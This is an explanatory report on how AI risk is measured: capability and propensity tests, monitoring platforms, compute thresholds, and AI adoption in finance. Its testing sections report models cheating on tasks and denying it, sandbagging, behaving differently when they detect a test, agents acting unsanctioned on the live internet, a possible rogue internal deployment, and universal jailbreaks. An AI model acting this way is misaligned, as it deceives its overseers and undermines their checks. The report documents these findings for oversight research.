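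The two methods differ less in their mathematics than in what they are meant to represent. Murray and colleagues already arrange their scenario models as Bayesian networks, with benchmark scores as nodes that influence several steps at once. This captures some of the tendency of capabilities to rise together. A larger project could put detailed scenarios inside a broader network.

Both methods also share some weaknesses. Most current models describe risk at a single moment, while attackers and defenders adapt to each other within days. Any set of scenarios also covers only part of what could go wrong, so workshop participants suggested that many present estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government choose between two defences, but declaring a system safe requires an upper bound.

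The participants largely agreed that the field will need several models instead of one. Weather forecasters combine models with different assumptions and weight each by how accurate its past predictions were. AI risk has no comparable record of predictions, but comparing models can still be useful. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly cost of fraud, while both indicate that checks at banks would prevent more of it than warnings to customers. For many decisions, that ranking matters more than the dollar figure. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the models rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts, because they may share mistakes.

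## Tracking what AI models can do and tend to do

Scenario models and Bayesian networks need evidence about AI models, and most of it comes from tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do when a skilled user tries to get the most out of it. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do in a given situation, including things nobody asked for. For example, a voice model might be capable of imitating a bank's customer well enough to fool a clerk, while its propensity includes how often it refuses requests to do so.

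A model can have a capability without tending to use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models, partly for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the best success rate on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. The rise in skill was a good reason to watch later models closely, but it didn't mean the models of 2025 were about to escape.

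### Which models to test

Nobody can test every model in an ecosystem, and the best models to test depend on the harm. The most capable available model shows what the best-equipped users can do now and gives some warning of what others will be able to do later. For fraud, the most capable open-weight model may matter more, because criminals can download it and run it without a company monitoring them. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

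To estimate the risk of accidents, assessors need to know about the typical deployed model. If a bank's telephone assistant runs on a cheap older model, the mistakes its customers encounter depend on that model's error rate, even if an expensive new model has achieved a record score.

The most capable AI model may be one that the public cannot use. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" inside these companies without human knowledge. A tracker limited to released models would have missed these systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly warns that risks now emerge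 earlier, during development.

Even evaluators with access can't publish everything they see. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

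### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are usually the easiest indicator of capability to track, because an evaluator can rerun them on each new release with little effort. Some benchmarks measure knowledge through multiple-choice questions. Others measure skill, for instance by asking a model to break into a deliberately insecure computer and retrieve hidden text.

A high score can mislead if the problems were in the model's training data, since the model may have memorised the answers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models perform on safety tests, uses private problems for this reason.

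A low score can mislead too, because results depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text-processing budget that an unoptimised one needed. A benchmark score is therefore often closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what the model can do.

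Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Top scores that the organisation Concordia AI published for three cyber benchmarks in 2025 illustrate the difficulty:

| Benchmark | Top score a year earlier | Top score in 2025 | Gain in points | Gain relative to old score | Cut in shortfall from 100 |
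|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber (knowledge) | 68.9 | 88.0 | 19.1 | 28% | 61% |
| CyberSecEval 2 (exploiting software flaws) | 55.4 | 91.7 | 36.3 | 66% | 81% |
| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 25.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 60% | 20% |

CyBench has the smallest gain in points, but its gain relative to the old score is more than twice that of WMDP-Cyber. Relative to the remaining shortfall, WMDP-Cyber's gain is again much larger. The scores alone are not enough to decide which of these columns is right.

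The choice of scale affects claims that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Agreement between three measures is better evidence than a result from one, but it doesn't fully answer Lewis, because stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve. An assessor can avoid much of the problem by asking whether a model has passed a particular point, such as completing a realistic attack without help.

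### Expert-graded tasks

Open-ended tasks are closer to real work, but somebody has to judge the answers. AISI uses private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. To set a baseline, it tested people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models' biology scores were about 60% higher than the experts', or roughly 61% (38% × 1.6).

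For longer tasks, AISI asks a model to write a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Language models then mark the protocol out of ten against a set of criteria, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI tried some of them in a real laboratory to check the marks. AISI acknowledges that checking the automatic markers is still a significant part of its work. A marker that gives higher marks to fluent, detailed answers could overrate a protocol containing a mistake that would ruin the experiment.

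The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and experts judge how many of the results meet a professional standard. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported a record of 16.1%, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about double the next-best model's score. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A nearly finished project counts as a failure, so gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump. The index is also a better guide to AI's usefulness to businesses than to what it could do for a criminal.

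### How long a task a model can finish

METR developed a measure called the "time horizon" that puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, run the model on tasks of many lengths, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon refers to the human's working time, so a model with a one-hour time horizon might need only five minutes for a task that takes an expert an hour.

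AISI applied the method to cyber tasks and found that the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at eight months at most, which means growth of at least about 2.8 times a year. By May 2026 AISI's estimate was down to four months, or growth of eight times a year, according to AESOP Academy (2026), which summarises a report by the investment firm Air Street Capital. In 2025, models did poorly on all but the easiest of the first three stages of one AISI practice network. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later completed an entire 32-step simulated attack on such a network, both within a single month.

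A 50% success rate is a low standard for many purposes. Suppose a model completes half of all one-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in each minute of work. It would then complete 90% of tasks lasting about nine minutes and 99% of tasks lasting just under a minute. A bank that wants to automate large transfers needs a success rate of at least 99%, but 50% may be enough for a fraudster who can easily try again.

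Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR has tested under the same conditions. Evaluators overstate the horizon if they count those runs as successes, but they may understate it if they count them as failures, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating.

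### How much a model helps a novice

Uplift studies test how well people perform with a model, rather than testing the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a study of biological threats in which novices attempt the core steps of a simulated attack, with and without access to a model. The difference in success rates directly estimates the marginal risk, as long as the people without the model can use everything else a real attacker could.

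AISI compared two groups of non-experts writing protocols for recovering a virus, one with leading models and the other with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this doesn't mean the model group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. A ratio of 4.7 would imply a success rate of about 34% with a model if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, or about 82% if 50% had.

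Someone with a workable protocol must still carry it out in the laboratory. AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The extra use may have helped them, but more determined novices may also have asked more questions and worked harder. Uplift studies also take time to recruit for and run, so the public may already be using a better model by the time results appear.

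### What models tend to do

Propensity tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record how often it does. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks earlier that year, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

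AISI discovered a more serious case by accident on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that researchers had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so 8% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. The incident shows that a capability test can reveal a propensity that researchers were not trying to measure.

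What a model tends to do depends on the situation, so a reassuring test result may not hold elsewhere. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. But the search could only detect intentions that a model wrote down, and in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. At a million runs a day, the same agent would misbehave about 100 times a day.

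Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get past a model's safeguards, is harder to classify because it depends on both the model's tendency to refuse and any filters its developer has added. Gray Swan reports that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of working against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If an attacker tried 20 times and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 69% against Gemini 4 Neon and 25% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the user after a few, but a single-attempt figure can still make safeguards look stronger than they are.

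### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform combines capability and propensity tests. It covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and is the first platform in China to track catastrophic AI risks in this way. The tests cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Unlike developers' own reports, the platform runs the same tests on competing companies' models.

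Each model receives a capability score and a safety score. Capability benchmarks include the cyber tests in the table above and tests of whether a model can correct faulty biological protocols. Safety benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists 31 jailbreak methods and how honest it is. Concordia uses honesty as a proxy for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. A Risk Index combines the two scores and is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones.

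Such an index can rank a weaker model as more dangerous. Suppose the index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety. A model that scores 90 out of 100 on both capability and safety would get 9 (90 × 10%), while a model that scores 50 on both would get 25 (50 × 50%). That ranking makes sense for a casual user who gives up after a refusal, but less sense for a skilled attacker who can get past the safeguards and use the much more capable model. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. Anyone building an index that gives credit for safeguards should therefore specify which attackers it is meant to cover.

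The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. This record can never fall, and it rises whenever a single new model is riskier than all earlier ones, so the increases don't measure how risk changed in the average model.

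The developers' records differed widely. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed consistently low on the index in every domain. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in cyber, biological and chemical risks, while xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe, so they made up most of the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety. On one test of harmful biology requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20% of them. Much more capable models have come out since, so the levels are out of date, but the spread between developers is still useful.

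Concordia AI has also assessed individual models. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a third-party evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the two agreed payment in advance. These terms protect the findings from DeepSeek's influence, but they don't require other developers to commission an assessment, and a developer with a worrying model has less reason to.

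### How the UK's findings compare

AISI's trends report and Concordia's first report cover much the same period, so the evidence is stronger where they agree. Both found that cyber skills were growing fast and that more capable models weren't reliably safer. In AISI's data, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, and a company's effort on defences seemed to matter far more. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in one leading system, and over seven hours to find one in another released six months later.

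The two reports differ on chemistry. Concordia reported slow improvement, partly because scores on a test of weapons-related knowledge had barely moved, whereas AISI found that models' performance in chemistry was quickly catching up with their performance in biology. AISI asked open-ended questions about designing experiments and laboratory techniques, and a model may improve at these after its factual knowledge has levelled off. Someone who saw only one report could draw the wrong conclusion about overall chemical risk.

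They also give different impressions of open-weight models. In Concordia's tests, these models were generally about as safe as closed ones, but AISI found them particularly hard to protect because users can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse and switch off any filters. Both findings can be right, because a refusal test shows how a model behaves as its developer released it, and a malicious user can modify it before using it.

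AISI doesn't name models or companies, and it presents trends without combining them into an index. This makes the report less useful to anyone choosing between models. But AISI sometimes tests models before release, compares them with human experts and runs laboratory studies, none of which benchmarks can replace. It also warns that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, since it often can't retrain them for a task and doesn't always build a custom scaffold.

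### Training compute as a proxy

All these tests require a finished or partly finished model. Regulators wanted something that they could check earlier and more cheaply, and many chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. A common approximation is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and it is hard to hide from the chip supplier. Only rich companies can afford a large training run. Models trained with more operations have also generally been more capable. Laws in the European Union and California therefore use thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations,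 respectively.

Training compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as developers learn to do more with each operation. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would then no longer cover an equally capable model.

This has already happened to some extent. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute of Claude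 models, so even this proxy for capability was hard to observe.

The original post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute. One reply pointed out that the largest Claude models might still have exceeded 10^26 operations, which is consistent with a disclosure about "most" models. A figure for most models doesn't establish how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which is what matters for such agreements.

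Lowering the training-compute threshold would cover more models for a while. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to comments by its co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) by the Chinese news site IT之家. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. As AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, capabilities could improve faster even if training runs don't grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although code volume is only a rough proxy for research progress.

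Pretraining loss is a possible alternative that reflects some algorithmic progress. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

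Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so it can miss differences in capability. According to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different data. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building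 new systems.

### From capability to risk

Even a perfect capability score would not measure risk, because harm also depends on who has the model and how well the targets defend themselves. Defenders can use new capabilities too. A model that finds software flaws gets the same score whether a criminal uses it to break in or a company uses it to repair the flaws first.

AISI's research on persuasion shows that high capability scores don't necessarily mean a model causes harm in ordinary use. Larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, and special training made models more persuasive still. Models also tended to make more inaccurate claims when pushed to be persuasive. But when AISI compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet, both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount. This result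 doesn't rule out harm, because the chatbots were answering questions, while a political campaign might use one to persuade. Other studies have also found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

Defenders of capability-first monitoring can accept all this and still argue that capability deserves the most attention. Evaluators can measure it before release, when a developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Several AI companies therefore specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. Early measurement also gives everyone else time to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users gaining practical access to it. It expects strong safeguards on the leading models to lengthen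 that period but not make it permanent, because building a model with a given capability keeps getting cheaper.

Capability also limits what misuse is possible. If a model cannot help a novice make a weapon under any conditions, how many people use it and how strong its safeguards are hardly matter for that danger. I think this is the better of the two replies, because it lets an assessor set some dangers aside without predicting what criminals will do.

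However, the limit is only as reliable as the test. An evaluator who used a poor scaffold, or whose model was sandbagging, could conclude that a danger was absent when it wasn't. The argument also weakens as models improve. Once a model can provide the help, its score no longer rules out the danger, and the risk depends on access, safeguards and the people who use the model.

A model's limited capabilities restrict how it can be misused, but many accidents happen because a model is bad at its job. For example, a benefits office that relies on a weak model may wrongly refuse thousands of claims. Such accidents are one reason past harms correlate only weakly with capability.

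## Tracking how widely AI is adopted and what it is used for

The harm a weak model does at a benefits office depends on how many claims it handles and whether anyone checks the ones it rejects. Assessors can't learn either from testing the model, so they need adoption data on who uses AI, for what, and how heavily.

Adoption is a common measure of exposure to AI risk. It works best for accidents, since a faulty model mostly harms the people and organisations that rely on it. It works less well for misuse, because someone who has never used AI can still lose money to a voice-cloning scam.

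The word covers at least five things, which can change separately:

- Breadth is how many people or organisations use AI.
- Depth is how much they rely on it.
- Autonomy is what the AI may do without a person's approval.
- Criticality is what else fails if the AI fails.
- Concentration is how many users depend on the same supplier.

Suppose 5,000 employees at one bank use a chatbot to draft emails. At another bank, ten employees supervise a model that decides 2,000 loan applications a day, and nobody reviews most of its decisions. Measured by number of users, AI adoption is 500 times higher at the first bank. But if both models failed, the first bank's staff would write their own emails, while the second bank would have to stop lending or lend badly. Neither bank's user count would include the loan applicants, whose exposure is ambient because the model affects them without their using it.

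### What the headline figures count

The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) cite these figures in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* and add that a third of people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

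Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. Developers' own counts are larger still. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) reported that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users.

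| Source | Latest figure | Who or what it counts | Minimum use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 20.2% (2025) | Firms in OECD countries | The firm reports using AI |
| Census Bureau | About 25% (late 2026) | US businesses | The business reports using AI |
| Gallup | 53% (third quarter of 2026) | US employees | A few times a year, at work |
| Gallup | 16% (third quarter of 2026) | US employees | Daily, at work |
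| OpenAI | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | Users worldwide | Weekly |
| Google | Over 1 billion (October 2026) | Users of the Gemini app | Monthly |

The Census Bureau and Gallup figures differ but could both be right, because the Census Bureau surveys firms and Gallup surveys workers. If 90 firms have five employees each, ten firms have 500 each, and only the ten large firms use AI, then 10% of firms use it, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. The OECD's business statistics generally leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which makes them hard to compare with a survey that includes very small ones.

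Employees may also use AI without telling their employer. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, calls this "shadow AI" in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report. A manager could truthfully answer that the firm has not adopted AI even if half the staff paste documents into a chatbot. Gallup's question is therefore better for an assessor worried about leaks of confidential data.

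User counts from OpenAI and Google can't be added together, because many people use both companies' products and the counts cover different periods. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user every month but as a weekly user in only about one week out of four. The counts also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Some criteria in European law refer to user numbers, so the counting method can also matter legally.

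### How definitions change the figure

The measured rate of AI adoption depends on how AI is defined. Suppose that 80 of 100 banks use software that has learned to recognise fraud from past transactions and 25 use chatbots, including 20 that use both. The adoption rate is 80% if AI means machine learning, 25% if it means generative AI, and 85% if it means either. Most survey respondents don't have such a definition in mind, so their answers may also depend on which products have been in the news.

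Financial authorities do not share a single definition of AI. In a survey that informed the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), some authorities used the OECD's definition or the one in the European Union's AI Act, others had written their own, and a few had none.

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. The Census Bureau's survey, as the FSB described it in 2025, included a question about whether a firm was using AI to produce goods and services. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements might have said no, but would probably say yes if asked about AI in any part of the business. Anyone comparing a figure from that period with a later one needs to check that the wording stayed the same.

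Britain has one of the longer series for a single sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The 2022 edition's title refers to machine learning rather than AI, so a little of the increase may come from the change of subject. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that the figure was 86% by October 2026.

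Breadth becomes less useful as it approaches 100%. From 86%, it can rise by only 14 more points, however firms' use of AI changes. A bank that goes from one experimental chatbot to running its whole lending business on AI still counts as one adopter. In a sector like British finance, further changes in exposure will therefore appear mainly in the other four dimensions.

### Depth, autonomy and criticality

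Frequency of use is the simplest indicator of depth of adoption. Gallup's figures imply that about 30% of employees who use AI at work use it daily (16 ÷ 53). Frequency alone can mislead, because a company that uses a model only once a year, to prepare its accounts, may still depend on it heavily. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, separately covers what share of firms use AI, what share of their staff use it, how often they use it and how important the tools are to the business.

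Autonomy is harder to measure. Jakubowski reports that autonomous trading and execution remain limited in UK finance despite high AI adoption. The FSB's consultation report also found little evidence of generative AI trading fully on its own, though firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

A rule that a person must approve each decision doesn't guarantee much supervision. An employee who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one, and may start to accept whatever the software proposes, a tendency called automation bias. The share of proposals that reviewers reject would be a useful additional indicator, although a low share could mean either careless reviewers or a very good model.

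Criticality depends on what the model is used for. Suppose that a bank uses one language model both to draft emails and to decide loan applications, and that the model makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases in each job. The employee who asked for an email draft will probably catch most of the mistakes, and a confused recipient can write back. Some of the mistakes in loan decisions are almost impossible to detect. When the model refuses a good borrower, the applicant sees only the refusal, and the bank never finds out that this person would have repaid because it never made the loan.

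Such mistakes can also reinforce themselves. The FSB's consultation report warns that biased outcomes generate new data, which influence later decisions. If the model wrongly refuses self-employed people, the bank will have few records of them repaying, and a later model trained on those records may refuse them too. A refused applicant could normally try another lender, but that doesn't help if the other lender uses the same model.

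An AI system's risk depends on its autonomy and access as well as its purpose. An email assistant that can read every message in the company and send replies by itself may be more dangerous than a loan model that only sorts applications for a human to read. Adoption data therefore needs to record all three.

### How assessors find out what people use AI for

Surveys are the usual method. They can cover many firms and ask directly what AI is used for, but they rely on someone at each firm knowing the answer. Voluntary surveys may also draw an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 firms use AI, and that 60% of the users reply but only 30% of the others do. There would be 240 replies from users and 180 from non-users, so the survey's estimate of adoption would be 57%.

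Developers can analyze what people type. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published analyses in which software sorts conversations into categories such as coding, writing or health. This method doesn't depend on people's memories and can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about. But each developer sees only its own products. The logs also don't record what happened after a request, and they may not show who made it. A question about a loan application might come from a loan officer, an applicant or a student.

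Rare, harmful uses are particularly hard to measure from logs. If 100 of a million conversations involve fraud, a classifier that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag 90 fraudulent conversations and about 1,000 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the flags would be correct, and an analyst who reported the raw number of flags would overstate fraud roughly elevenfold.

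Procurement records show what organisations buy, from whom and often for what purpose. They are useful for studying governments, which publish many of their contracts, and for finding common suppliers. But a contract for 10,000 licences doesn't show whether 10,000 people use the product or 500. Procurement records also omit free tools and AI features that a supplier adds to software the customer already had.

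These methods fail in different ways, so it is better to use more than one. If a ministry has bought 10,000 licences and only a few hundred employees report using AI, someone should find out whether the licences are going unused or employees are reluctant to admit using them.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

Finance is probably the sector where officials have thought hardest about such measurements. South Africa, as president of the G20 group of large economies, asked the FSB how authorities could monitor AI adoption and the weaknesses it might create. For its October 2025 report, the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It also interviewed authorities experienced in monitoring and spoke to banks, academics and AI suppliers.

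The FSB distinguishes direct indicators of AI adoption from proxies. Direct indicators include an inventory of AI uses, broken down by financial activity, type of AI and importance to the firm. Such an inventory would separate a bank that uses AI for email from one that uses it for loans. Proxies include AI patents, job advertisements and spending on technology. They are easier to collect because authorities can often get them without asking firms to report more data.

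Patents can be a misleading proxy for AI adoption. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. AI's share of their applications grew for most of that time but levelled off in the last three years, while generative AI was spreading through offices around the world. Patents are better evidence of what banks invent than of what they use, because a bank that buys a chatbot has no reason to patent anything.

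Some risks can be tracked only through proxies, including the risk that firms using similar models will all trade the same way at once. The FSB found no direct indicator of this risk and suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model. It also points to a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volumes, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. If markets change when ChatGPT stops working, some traders presumably rely on it. This method has the advantage of not requiring a survey of traders, but a busy news day might both overload the chatbot and affect trading.

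The FSB's most detailed indicators concern dependence on outside suppliers. A selection shows what each can contribute:

| What authorities want to know | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside | Share of AI applications that third parties provide; share that use pre-trained models |
| How critical it is | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers in banks' recovery plans |
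| How concentrated supply is | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or closely connected suppliers |
| How easily firms could switch | Cost and time of switching; number of competitive alternatives |
| How far a failure could spread | Share of the sector's assets at firms whose critical operations rely on third-party AI |

The last row is a good correction to a simple count of firms. If three of 100 institutions rely on a supplier for critical operations, a simple count puts reliance at 3%. If those three hold 60% of the sector's assets, the share of assets is a much better guide to the possible effects of an outage.

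### What authorities found difficult

Even apparently factual questions caused trouble because firms defined terms differently. Some firms that modify a supplier's model report it as third-party AI, while others report it as their own. Suppose a bank has 100 AI applications, of which 20 come straight from suppliers and 30 are modified versions of suppliers' models. Its third-party share is 50% if it counts the modified models and 20% if it doesn't.

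Cost was another difficulty. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded to the FSB collected data every year, and none did so more often. The Bank of England says Britain's survey runs every two years. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If that rate held for two years, the tasks would become 64 times as long between one survey and the next. Annual data on adoption are slow for technology that changes this quickly, though they may be adequate for older software. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey by keeping the questions simple, which suggests that a short, frequent survey might be more useful than a long one.

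Authorities struggled most to measure criticality. To judge it, a supervisor needs to know both how a model fits into a firm's operations and how many other firms depend on the same model, data or supplier. The few authorities that measured it mostly relied on firms' own ratings, but a firm may not discover that a service is critical until the service stops. Asking firms to switch off a service for a day, under controlled conditions, would give better evidence, though it would cost far more than a questionnaire.

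The FSB also found that collecting data on adoption was easier than linking it to any particular danger. Authorities often learn about AI through general rules on suppliers or computer incidents, which apply to all technologies. Most of those interviewed wanted to keep this approach. It spares firms from filing duplicate reports, but authorities can't use an incident report to estimate AI risk if it doesn't mention AI.

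### Dependence on the same suppliers

Organizations that share an AI supplier are more likely to lose their AI at the same time, even if each loses it no more often. Suppose five banks each use a different AI supplier, and each supplier independently fails on 1% of days. The probability that all five banks lose their AI on a given day is one in ten billion. If the banks share one supplier with the same failure rate, all five lose it on one day in a hundred. Each bank loses its AI equally often in both cases, so an assessment of any single bank would show no difference.

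A shared supplier may be more reliable than five small ones. The FSB accepts that well-resourced suppliers can improve security and resilience, and adds that a firm with too many suppliers may find its systems hard to manage. The case for spreading use across several suppliers is strongest when simultaneous failures would do much more harm than the same failures on separate days, as with payments.

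The FSB's case study of generative AI explains why finance depends on so few companies. It divides the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies dominate cloud computing. Building a large model is so expensive that a financial firm often has to use someone else's or do without generative AI. Some companies also operate in several layers and encourage customers to buy everything from them.

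An assessor who looks at only one layer can miss a supplier that many organizations depend on. For example, five banks might use models from five developers, all of which run on the same cloud. The largest model supplier would have a 20% share, while the cloud provider would have 100%. Open-weight models help somewhat, because a bank can store one and keep running it if the developer closes. But the bank still needs chips, and if it runs the model in the cloud, it still depends on the cloud provider.

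British data show how quickly dependence on outside AI suppliers can grow. According to the FSB, third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the suppliers firms named, up from 18%. For cloud services, the top three accounted for about three quarters. These supplier shares measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much they relied on it.

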